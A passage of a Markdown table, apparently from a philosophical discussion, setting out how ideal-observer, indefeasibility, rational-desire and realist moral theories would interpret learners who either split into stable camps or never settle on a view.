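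| **Several stable camps** that disagree on most questions | Brandt's worry looks justified, and the theory may have to become relativist or accept that few acts are right or wrong. | Either the camps still lack some experience or argument, or many moral questions have no answer. | If no camp has made a mistake in reasoning, there may be no moral facts. | At most one camp is right on each disputed question, and reflection is an unreliable way to find out which. |
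| **No stable view**, with verdicts that keep changing | The learners fail the consistency condition, so they reveal little about ideal observers. | The learners have not settled on beliefs that anyone could test for indefeasibility. | The learners' desires are too incoherent for them to count as rational agents, so their disagreement proves nothing. | Moral truths may still exist, but these learners can't detect them. |
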